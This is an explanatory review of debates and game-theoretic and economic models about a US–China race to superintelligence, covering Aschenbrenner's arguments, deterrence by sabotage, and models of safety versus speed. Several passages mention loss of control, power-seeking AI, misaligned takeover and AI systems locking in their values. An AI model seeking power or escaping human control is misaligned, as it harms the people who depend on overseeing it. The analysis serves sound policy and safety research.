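They dismiss the case of the unaware rival too quickly. Aschenbrenner claims that China will take superintelligence seriously later, so America should build a lead while it can. But China would then find itself far behind a nearly finished project, when an attack would be most tempting. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that war would follow. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues also point out that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where an AI race could push an existing dispute into war.

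The argument about control is harder to answer. A decisive advantage requires a very sudden leap, because rivals could keep up or interfere if AI improved gradually. But people are also most likely to lose control during a sudden leap, because methods that worked on one generation of systems may fail on a far more capable one, and nobody would have time to invent new ones. Losing control of a system that could defeat every army on Earth would be terrible. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely loss of control is. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

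If America gets past both dangers, the few people in charge of the system, whether in a company or a security agency, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, and a coup would become much easier. An irreversible American tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, just as a Chinese one would. Aschenbrenner sees the temptation to seize power and hopes that Americans can rely on the wisdom of the Constitution's framers. Katzke and Futerman reply that a hurried and secret project would escape the checks the framers designed. They think a superintelligence would need to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should, and that working out how to build one that does requires time and public debate.

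Even fairly good odds at each barrier leave a poor chance of passing all three. If America had a 90% chance of avoiding war, an 80% chance of keeping control after that and an 80% chance of then remaining a democracy, its overall chance would be about 58%.

### Why racing might serve nobody

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider only whether racing serves a country's own interests. They begin by granting that AGI is feasible soon, that it gives a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is racing or likely to. They then revise the payoffs to one country in three steps:

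| | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0), so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

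The second row reflects five risks: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI, a preventive war, smaller disruptions that build up until society collapses, and an unintended, gradual transfer of power to machines. Solving alignment removes only the first. If each of the five had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23%, and solving alignment would reduce it only to about 19%. A catastrophe here means any event that kills 100 million people, so humanity could recover from some of these.

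Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race makes much safety research less useful. Many researchers work on tests that show when a system has become too capable for its developers to handle safely, and such a warning is of little use to a developer who won't risk stopping. Aschenbrenner could answer that he wants America to have a lead so that it can stop. They would then disagree about whether a project that had hurried for years would actually stop. The Manhattan Project barely paused when Germany dropped out of the race, which supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

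Even with the risks counted, racing is still the better choice in the second row, whatever the rival does. The case against racing therefore also depends on doubts about what the winner would gain. AI at one level of capability may not dominate AI that is only slightly behind, so a country might have to reach level 30 while its rivals were still at level 15. Rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres to stop such a gap from opening. AI companies generally rate only two or three on a five-level security scale, whose top level can keep out the best-resourced spies. An intelligence explosion might create a large gap anyway, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no country would have the advantage.

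Adding the gains from cooperation turns the game into a trust dilemma, in which each country does best to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Katzke and Futerman reach the same conclusion without doubting that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, because they think winning is very dangerous for the winner.

How much a country needs to trust its rival depends on the payoffs. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then with the bottom row of the table, holding back is better when 5*p* > 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so *p* has to be above one third. The illustrative payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap* are 10 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, and 2 for a lone racer whose rival gets 0. With those payoffs, *p* only has to be above about 11%. Katzke and Futerman infer that restraint could be sensible even if inspections were far from perfect.

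But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers means much, and the trust needed depends on the exact values. Aschenbrenner thinks that being the only country not racing would be a disaster. If that outcome were worth −20 and the rest of the bottom row stayed the same, *p* would have to be above 91%. If both countries racing were also worth −20, any trust at all would be enough. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether both countries racing is nearly as bad as only the rival racing.

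Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because a superintelligence project would need vast data centres, which satellites can see. They cite research suggesting that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and when the technology isn't integrated into the economy. They think a superintelligence project meets both conditions, which is doubtful. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, write that powerful corporations are already financing several projects meant to lead to superintelligence, and such companies also sell AI to the public. Inspectors would have to decide which new commercial model came too close to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman admit that inspection would be harder still if developers could spread training over many sites or needed less computing power.

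### Whose survival is at stake

Political scientists use the word "securitisation" for presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. Presenting superintelligence as a threat to the free world suggests that the free world should win the race, while presenting it as a threat to humanity suggests that everyone should hold back.

Nathan Sears studied why great powers fail to securitise threats to humanity. In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, he argues that no nation can outlive humanity, so a government that puts national survival first ought to treat a threat to humanity as a threat to its nation. He takes governments' failure to eliminate such threats as a problem for the theory that states put survival first.

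Katzke and Futerman reply with an example in which America is about to build a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. America also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build the superintelligence, knowingly putting all of humanity at risk. So a government can put survival first and still accept a threat to humanity.

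The example works only because the government counts domination by China as no better than extinction. If 5 of the 20 percentage points are loss of control and 15 are Chinese domination, America should hold back when extinction is more than three times as bad as domination. Arthur Compton, who had warned in 1942 that German bombs might soon fall, later went further and said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

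American talk of a race to superintelligence could also persuade China's leaders to start racing, if they are not doing so already. Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people and organisations associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from policies against a rival. Aschenbrenner's fund gave him a financial interest as well, although that does not make his argument wrong.

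The evidence that China is racing is thin. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that governments have invested relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers still move between countries, and that many developers release their models for anyone to download. A commenter on *How did Leopold do?* (2026), an AI-compiled scorecard of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024 but saw little sign of a national push towards AGI. The Chinese government was even discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, apparently to help its own chip industry. All this is evidence about the present, and Aschenbrenner predicted that China would change course when AI became more impressive. A government could also begin a race in secret.

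### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They reject a bid for dominance and rely on deterrence rather than trust. A country about to build superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it loses control of the system or keeps it, so they expect the rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might secretly spoil its training runs, then attack its computers openly, and as a last resort fire missiles at its data centres. If every country expects this, none will try to win outright.

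Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and they think it already exists. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell each other clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside. They also want governments to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and make more chips at home. Katzke and Futerman treat the likelihood of attack as a danger of racing, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want to use it to prevent the race.

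Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could gain some time but could not last indefinitely. Chips and algorithms would keep improving, and a dangerous system might eventually not need a data centre large enough to find and attack. The threat could also become more violent. If AI made computer systems much more secure, cyberattacks and covert sabotage might stop working, leaving only missiles. A government that wrongly believed a data centre held a forbidden system might then bomb it and start a nuclear war.

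The threat also works only if governments already believe it. A government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy won't expect anyone to attack its data centres. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a country would strike a nuclear-armed rival over an AI project. The threat would become more believable as a project came close to success, but by then the leading country would have little time to back down and much to gain by finishing.

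Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that countries would train AI systems to work against their rivals, which might encourage the systems to seek power. They are unsure how much this would add to the risk, since countries would train AI to serve their own interests anyway. They don't decide whether deterrence would be more dangerous than a race, which could also lead to nuclear war. At best, deterrence leaves time to solve alignment or negotiate an agreement, so it could lead to a safe state only with a plan for doing one of these.

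### A rival that will race anyway

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They assign a value of 1 to both countries racing and 0 to letting the rival race alone, which makes racing the better choice in that case. They add that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival, which could reverse this order, but they leave that possibility aside.

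A defender of racing can make a strong case here. Suppose that China will race regardless, and that it has a 30% chance of losing control if it races alone. If America joins, both countries cut corners and the risk rises to 45%, but America wins in 60% of the cases where nobody loses control. Let a safe American victory be worth 1 and a Chinese one *x*, where *x* is 0 if Chinese rule would itself be an existential catastrophe. Staying out is worth 0.7*x*, and joining is worth

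0.55 × (0.6 + 0.4*x*) = 0.33 + 0.22*x*.

Joining is better if *x* is below about 0.69. If *x* is 0.2, joining is worth 0.37 and staying out 0.14, and staying out becomes better only if the risk with both racing exceeds 79%. Someone who expects a Chinese victory to bring permanent tyranny will therefore accept a very high risk of losing control. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

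Much depends on *x*. Communist China has changed greatly since Mao's death, and a victorious Chinese government might change again, or might leave other countries alone. Aschenbrenner himself says he doesn't know the government's intentions. But he argues that superintelligence would prevent the kind of coups and uprisings that ended earlier dictatorships, which is a good reason not to set *x* close to 1.

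Much also depends on how certain it is that China would race even if America held back. Suppose instead that China might hold back if America did, that mutual restraint would be worth 0.9, and that an American race would certainly bring China in. If *x* is still 0.2, restraint is better when the chance that China would hold back is above about 31%, so a government could believe that its rival will probably race and still do better by holding back.

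America could also prepare for a rival's race without starting one. Tighter security at AI laboratories, which Aschenbrenner wanted, would protect an American lead whether or not America raced, and intelligence agencies could watch for signs that China had started racing. If an intelligence explosion takes only months, America might not be able to catch up after such a warning. That is the best reason to start early, but it assumes that America would not already have much of a lead.

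Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing alignment methods with rivals, because no country benefits if another loses control of a superintelligence. They cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Some alignment methods might also help a rival build useful systems faster, so a government would have to choose carefully what to share. But if China will race whatever America does, Americans have even more reason to help reduce its risk of losing control.

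## What mathematical models say about speed and racing

By November 2019, long before he published *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner had drafted a paper on whether economic growth makes humanity more or less likely to survive. He later reworked the idea with the economist Philip Trammell, and the result is probably the best general argument for speed. Its model has a single planner for the whole world, so it can't by itself justify a race against anyone. Like Kreps, Aschenbrenner and Trammell argue that speed can shorten a dangerous period, but they apply this to technology as a whole.

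### Getting through the danger sooner

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) begin *Existential Risk and Growth* with what they call state risk. The chance of an existential catastrophe in any year depends only on which technologies exist, and the speed at which people invent new ones makes no difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that technology has to pass through three stages with annual risks of 0.5%, 2% and 1%, and is safe after that. If each stage lasts ten years, humanity's chance of surviving all three is

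0.995¹⁰ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 70%.

At twice the speed, each stage lasts five years and the chance rises to about 84%. People living through the acceleration might well conclude, wrongly, that speed was making things worse overall, because their annual risk would jump from 0.5% to 2% five years sooner.

More generally, the chance of survival is

exp(−∫ δ(*A*)/*Ȧ* d*A*),

where δ(*A*) is the annual risk at technology level *A* and *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology passes through that level. A higher speed makes the integral smaller. A speed of zero makes it infinite, so a society that stops for good at any level with some risk will eventually have its catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The annual risk might be lower, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably go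 wrong.

Speed helps only if the later stages are safe. Thorstad asked what would make them safe, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that wealth would. In their second model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning a risky product. If people could consume *A* but consume only a share *x* of it, the annual risk is a constant times *A*ᵅ*x*ᵝ. The risk rises as better technology increases *A*, and falls as the planner gives up consumption, which lowers *x*. While people are poor, the planner gives up nothing and the risk rises. Once they are rich, further consumption adds little to their lives and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more and more on safety and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists draw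 for pollution.

Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, and if γ is 2, each adds half as much as the one before. In this model the annual risk eventually falls in proportion to *C*¹⁻ᵞ, where *C* is consumption, so with γ = 1.5 it halves whenever consumption quadruples. Humanity then has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, the risk levels off or falls too slowly, and catastrophe is certain in the end.

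Safety spending also has to be effective enough that risk would fall if a society froze its consumption and put all further growth into safety. In the formula, this means that β is larger than α. The result holds at any discount rate, so the planner doesn't have to care much about distant generations. It does, however, require someone to set sensible policy for the whole world.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration assumes γ = 1.5, 2% growth and a risk today of 0.1% a year, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of long-term survival. If technology then jumps ten years ahead, humanity skips about 1.1 percentage points of accumulated risk, and its chance of survival rises by only about 0.7 points. An AI race that gained ten years would therefore leave humanity worse off if it added more than about 1.1% of existential risk. With a risk today of 1% a year, the break-even point would be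 about 10%, so the case for haste is much stronger for someone who thinks the world is already very dangerous for reasons other than AI.

### When speed stops helping

The forum post *Summary*, which condenses Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, lists his objections to an early version of the model. One is that it made consumption the source of the danger, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from technology. The newer version makes technology dangerous, which seems to answer this objection. His objection that real governments may not behave as well as the planner still stands. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that the risk may never decline if people can't coordinate to act on it, or if powerful AI systems lock in their values before anyone notices the danger.

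A bigger difficulty for AI is that the acceleration has to bring forward protective technologies as much as dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample in which the annual risk is technology divided by (1 + *t*)², where *t* is time, so safety tools improve over time regardless of how fast other technology grows. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + *t*, the total risk is finite and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving. If it grows like (1 + *t*)¹·⁵, the total risk is infinite and the chance of surviving is zero.

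An AI race looks more like the counterexample than a balanced acceleration. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI develops twice as fast, developers have only half as long to do safety research with each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it. They therefore know less about safety when they reach any given level of capability. Better AI could also do better safety research, but this would make up for the lost time only if safety research sped up as much as everything else.

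The danger may also come from inventing a technology rather than from having it, as with Bostrom's urn. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. If each invention carries a fixed risk, speed does not affect the chance of survival, which would be 70% at either pace in the three-stage example. If hurried inventors make more mistakes, speed lowers that chance. For instance, if doubling the pace quadrupled the annual risk, the chance would fall to about 49%.

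The newest version of the paper accepts this. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Strategy* (2026), it says that faster growth increases transition risk when the annual risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. The safest growth rate is still above zero, as long as existing technology carries any risk. In the abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that this rate "may easily be high". This is a good argument against permanent stagnation but a weaker one for a sprint to superintelligence, because losing control of a new system is mostly a transition risk, and hurrying makes it more likely.

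### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones assumes the opposite, that using AI is dangerous and stopping is perfectly safe. He asks how long a society should keep using a technology that makes it richer every year but might kill everyone. Currie restates Jones's model and then adds a race to it in a draft bachelor's thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026).

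Let AI add *g* to growth each year and carry an annual extinction risk of δ. After *T* years, consumption has grown by a factor of *c* = e^(*gT*), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δ*T*). The planner maximises the welfare of survivors, *u*(*c*), multiplied by the chance of survival. One more year of AI adds *g*·*c*·*u*′(*c*) to welfare and costs δ·*u*(*c*) in expected loss of life, so the planner stops when

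*u*(*c*) / (*c*·*u*′(*c*)) = *g*/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Currie puts it at about 6 for the United States today. With *g* = 10% and δ = 1%, the planner goes on until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

How long that takes depends on γ. If γ is 1, the value of life rises by only 0.1 a year, from 6 to 10 in forty years. If γ is higher, people soon have most of what money can do for them, and the value of life rises much faster. The stopping condition gives these results:

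| γ | Years of AI | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

The planner would therefore accept either a one-in-three or a one-in-fifty chance of extinction from the same technology with the same annual risk, depending on γ, which describes how much people enjoy being rich. If the annual risk were above about 1.7%, the planner would not use AI for any value of γ. With γ = 1, a lower annual risk can also lead to a higher total risk. At 0.5% a year instead of 1%, the planner would use AI for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction.

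The value of a year of life reflects what people pay to protect themselves. It leaves out the generations who would never exist after an extinction, and anyone who counts them would stop much sooner. In later work, Jones considers how much to spend on reducing the risk. According to Currie, he finds that spending around 2% of GDP is best if the existential risk is around 1%, and compares this with what countries gave up to fight Covid-19.

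### Racing to the precipice

Both models assume somebody is in charge. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum thread about Aschenbrenner's early draft, objected that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich people become. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modeled that fear in a simple game.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and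 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* measures enmity between teams, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The clearest case is the one in which everyone knows everyone's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It will therefore try to overtake only if

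*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the second team, so it chooses *s* = min(1, Δ/*e*). With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity *e* | Leader's safety *s* | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the middle row, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.4, the second team could win with a level of almost 0.4, for an expected payoff of almost 0.4. Standing aside would give it only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it would overtake. To prevent this, the leader has to choose 0.4 and accept a 60% chance of disaster.

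This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's view that a large lead lets the leader be more cautious. But only the ratio of Δ to *e* matters, so halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster as much as doubling the lead. A national sprint that doubled America's lead but made China twice as hostile would leave that chance unchanged.

In another case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, since nobody knows how hard AI is or which approach will work. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *e*·*s* more to it than letting someone else win. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that value is more than 1, the team chooses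 full safety.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability *x*. It then chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful and weak ones cut corners. Averaging over the possible capabilities gives an overall chance of disaster for each case:

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | Two teams, μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 |
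|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams don't know how close it is. A close race is very dangerous and a lopsided one is fairly safe, and teams that can't tell which kind they are in behave as if they were in an average one. Once they can see that the race is close, they take the risks that a close race rewards. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. They recommend merging teams and building trust, but admit that keeping capabilities secret could make trust harder to build.

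When μ is low, as in the middle column, teams differ little in skill and cutting corners decides the race. The technology mostly determines μ, though funders could favour approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage. Adding teams usually increases the danger, as the last column shows. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. The winner is then reckless only if every team is weak, which is less likely with five teams than with two.

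The game leaves out a good deal, including investment in a bigger lead and responses to what a rival does. Since *e* can't exceed 1, a rival's victory is never worse than a disaster, but extinction can be worse than losing only if losing is fairly pleasant.

Currie combines this game with Jones's economics. Two teams choose how much dangerous AI to use, the team with the more advanced total wins, and the loser gets a fraction 1 − *b* of the winner's consumption. With *b* = 0.3 and Jones's figures for growth and risk, a leader who is 3.6 units ahead can behave as the single planner would, and humanity has a 67% chance of survival. If the lead is half that size, the leader has to use more than three times as much AI to discourage the other team, and the chance drops to 25%. By then consumption would have grown a millionfold. People that rich seem unlikely to gamble their lives over 30% of their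 consumption, and in the model they presumably would not if γ were higher.

### Racing at a loss

In Armstrong's game, a team always expects some benefit from taking part, but in two models from the past year, developers race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of doom from AGI rises. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size, but above that size they keep racing even though they expect to lose from achieving it. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below the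 critical size. A government that restricts computing power without knowing which is the case could therefore make AGI more dangerous when it comes. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help, but only in some circumstances.

The finance researcher David Tan explains in more detail why anyone would race at a loss. In Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two players decide whether to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I*, the AGI is safe with probability π, and if it is safe the first to deploy gets a prize of *V*. If it isn't safe, both players lose *D*. In a race where the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

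deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)*D*.

The term with *D* is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying is therefore better whenever *V* is above *I*/π, however bad the catastrophe would be. If *I* = 1, π = 0.5 and *D* = 10, a player will deploy for any prize above 2, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 12. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the suicide region. At a prize of 8, the first to deploy expects to lose 2 but deploys anyway, because the alternative is an expected loss of 5. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until the prize reached 22.

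If *D* were 100 instead of 10, players would still deploy at 2, and the suicide region would extend to 102. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a government that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so the prospect of a worse war makes it more reluctant to strike.

The result gets worse when a player believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and the rival's only 40%. By deploying first, it expects to reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If a catastrophe is a loss of 10, that reduction is worth 1 to the player, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this the saviour premium. If both players think they are the more careful one, both will hurry for the sake of safety, and a greater fear of catastrophe will make them hurry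 more.

The algebra is right, but it assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy at once and with the same chance of disaster. Tan acknowledges this, since his players are already in the middle of a race. Suppose instead that when the first player waits, the rival deploys with probability *q* and otherwise nobody deploys. With a prize of 8, waiting now loses 5*q* on average, so it is better than deploying if *q* is below 40%. With *D* = 100, it is better if *q* is below 94%. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters a great deal, unless the first player is nearly certain that the rival will deploy. Tan thinks the acceleration of the American and Chinese race in 2024 and 2025, amid warnings from experts, is consistent with his model, but it is also consistent with leaders not believing the warnings.

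Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. The first is to make developers deposit money that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate, so that the catastrophe would no longer cancel out. The ideal deposit is 2*D*, twice the cost of global ruin. Tan admits nobody could pay that, though smaller deposits would help. The second is to promise the loser part of the prize. In the example with *D* = 10, the loser's share has to be about 45%, and it approaches half as the catastrophe gets worse. A government that expects to dominate the world by winning is unlikely to promise that much, and its rival would have little reason to trust the promise.

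Tan also doubts that inspections would be enough. While AGI is far off, they reassure each side that the other isn't close. But once they reveal that one side is nearly finished, the other may deploy an unsafe system rather than lose the race.

### When a pause pays

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a country's own interests. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C* to both, where *C* can be arbitrarily large. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses is less likely to win, but its victory carries no risk of catastrophe.

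If two states in the model are equally capable, defeat is worth nothing (*W* = 1) and uncertainty about the technology (σ) is 0.1, a state that races beats one that pauses about 82% of the time. If the rival pauses, pausing gives a state an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5, whereas racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), so pausing is better if *C* is above about 1.6. If the rival races, a state that pauses wins only 18% of the time, and pausing is better only if *C* is above about 8.9.

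Roussel and colleagues derive four "strategic worlds" from such thresholds. In Preemption, where *C* is below 1.6, both states race. In Trust, where *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states face Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, so each will pause only if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, where *C* is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

The fourth world, Subversion, occurs only when one state is ahead of the other. If the lead is 0.2 and *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader is confident enough to pause even though the other state races, and the other state races because it sees this as its only chance to overtake. This result counts against the hope that a comfortable American lead would make both countries careful.

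Pausing is easier when the rivalry is less bitter. With *W* = 0.7, the thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes pausing easier, because a sprint is less likely to succeed. With σ = 0.2, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2.

The model makes a moratorium look easier than it would be, because a state that pauses can still win. When two equal states both pause, each has an even chance of reaching superintelligence safely. That seems closer to slow, perfectly careful development than to a ban. Under a real ban, neither state would get superintelligence while the ban lasted. The game also ends when one side succeeds, so it leaves out the risk that someone later builds a second superintelligence less carefully.

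Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see *C* as higher. They cite open letters, polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries founded from November 2023 onwards. These show growing concern, but a minister who opens a safety institute may still think that losing to a rival would be worse than a 15% risk of disaster. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a moratorium, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

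All the games so far have a single decision. Real developers can watch each other for years and adjust, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the fastest possible development. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, the firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits, and the risk grows with the gap. The firms can race, or they can slow down so that safety research keeps up, which people in the industry call pacing.

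Both firms race when the hazard is low, but when it is high they pace even without government orders, because each is protecting its own future profits. At intermediate levels of hazard, either pattern can sustain itself, so two firms may be stuck in a race even though mutual restraint would be just as stable. Faster safety research and more patient firms favour pacing, but even safety research that advanced almost as fast as AI would not rule out a race.

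Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. Pacing then reduces the firms' annual profit growth by five percentage points, so it is more profitable than racing only if the chance of disaster, suitably averaged over the race, is above 5% a year. A risk of 2% a year would be appalling for everyone else, but these firms would still race because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also cared about losses to the rest of society.

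Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals can see a new system only after a delay, a firm can build a large lead before anyone responds, so cheating is more tempting. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safest, but in their game a team can use knowledge of a rival's strength only to decide how much risk to take. In a game that continues, each firm can also use it to check whether the other has kept its pace, and respond if it hasn't. Laboratories observe one another over years, so the continuing game seems more realistic until the last few months of a race, when Tan's worry about a final sprint applies.

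### Assumptions and data

These results disagree mostly because the models start in different places:

| Model | Assumption that drives the result | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Existing technology is dangerous, and progress speeds up safety equally | Faster growth can raise the total risk |
| Jones, as Currie restates him | Stopping is safe, and γ is known | A pause has its own risk, and the acceptable danger may change tenfold |
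| Armstrong and colleagues | Teams choose once, with fixed capabilities | Openness can help rivals restrain each other |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Safety and speed compete for the same resources | Extra speed need not cost safety |
| Tan | The rival will certainly deploy | A worse catastrophe deters deployment |
| Roussel and colleagues | A state that pauses can still win safely | Pausing is worth less |
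| Fudenberg and Koh | Safety research advances at a fixed rate | A race might speed it up or starve it |

Data settle very few of these questions. The best-measured number is γ, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies that estimate it to be above 1. But those studies concern ordinary incomes, and nobody has observed how people value money after becoming fifty times richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take their 0.1% annual risk from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. They chose the remaining numbers partly to make the curve easy to see.

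There is even less evidence behind the models of rivals. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk of catastrophe from racing on surveys of AI researchers, in which the median estimate for extinction is often around 5% and estimates for broader disasters are higher. If the risk were 5% instead, the level of fear of catastrophe needed to make a joint pause attractive would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9, but the level needed to make a state pause alone would fall from 8.9 to about 5.2, because in this model a racer who takes less risk also gains less speed.

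Currie says that the size of the lead and the treatment of the loser, *b*, are hard to estimate. He bases his estimate of *b* on Japan after its defeat in the Second World War. By 1980, Japan's income per person was about 77% of America's, which suggests that *b* is between 0.2 and 0.3. The outcome of that war is weak evidence about what the owner of a superintelligence would leave to everyone else. If *b* were 0.9, the same small lead that gave humanity a 25% chance of survival would give it a chance of less than one in 200,000.

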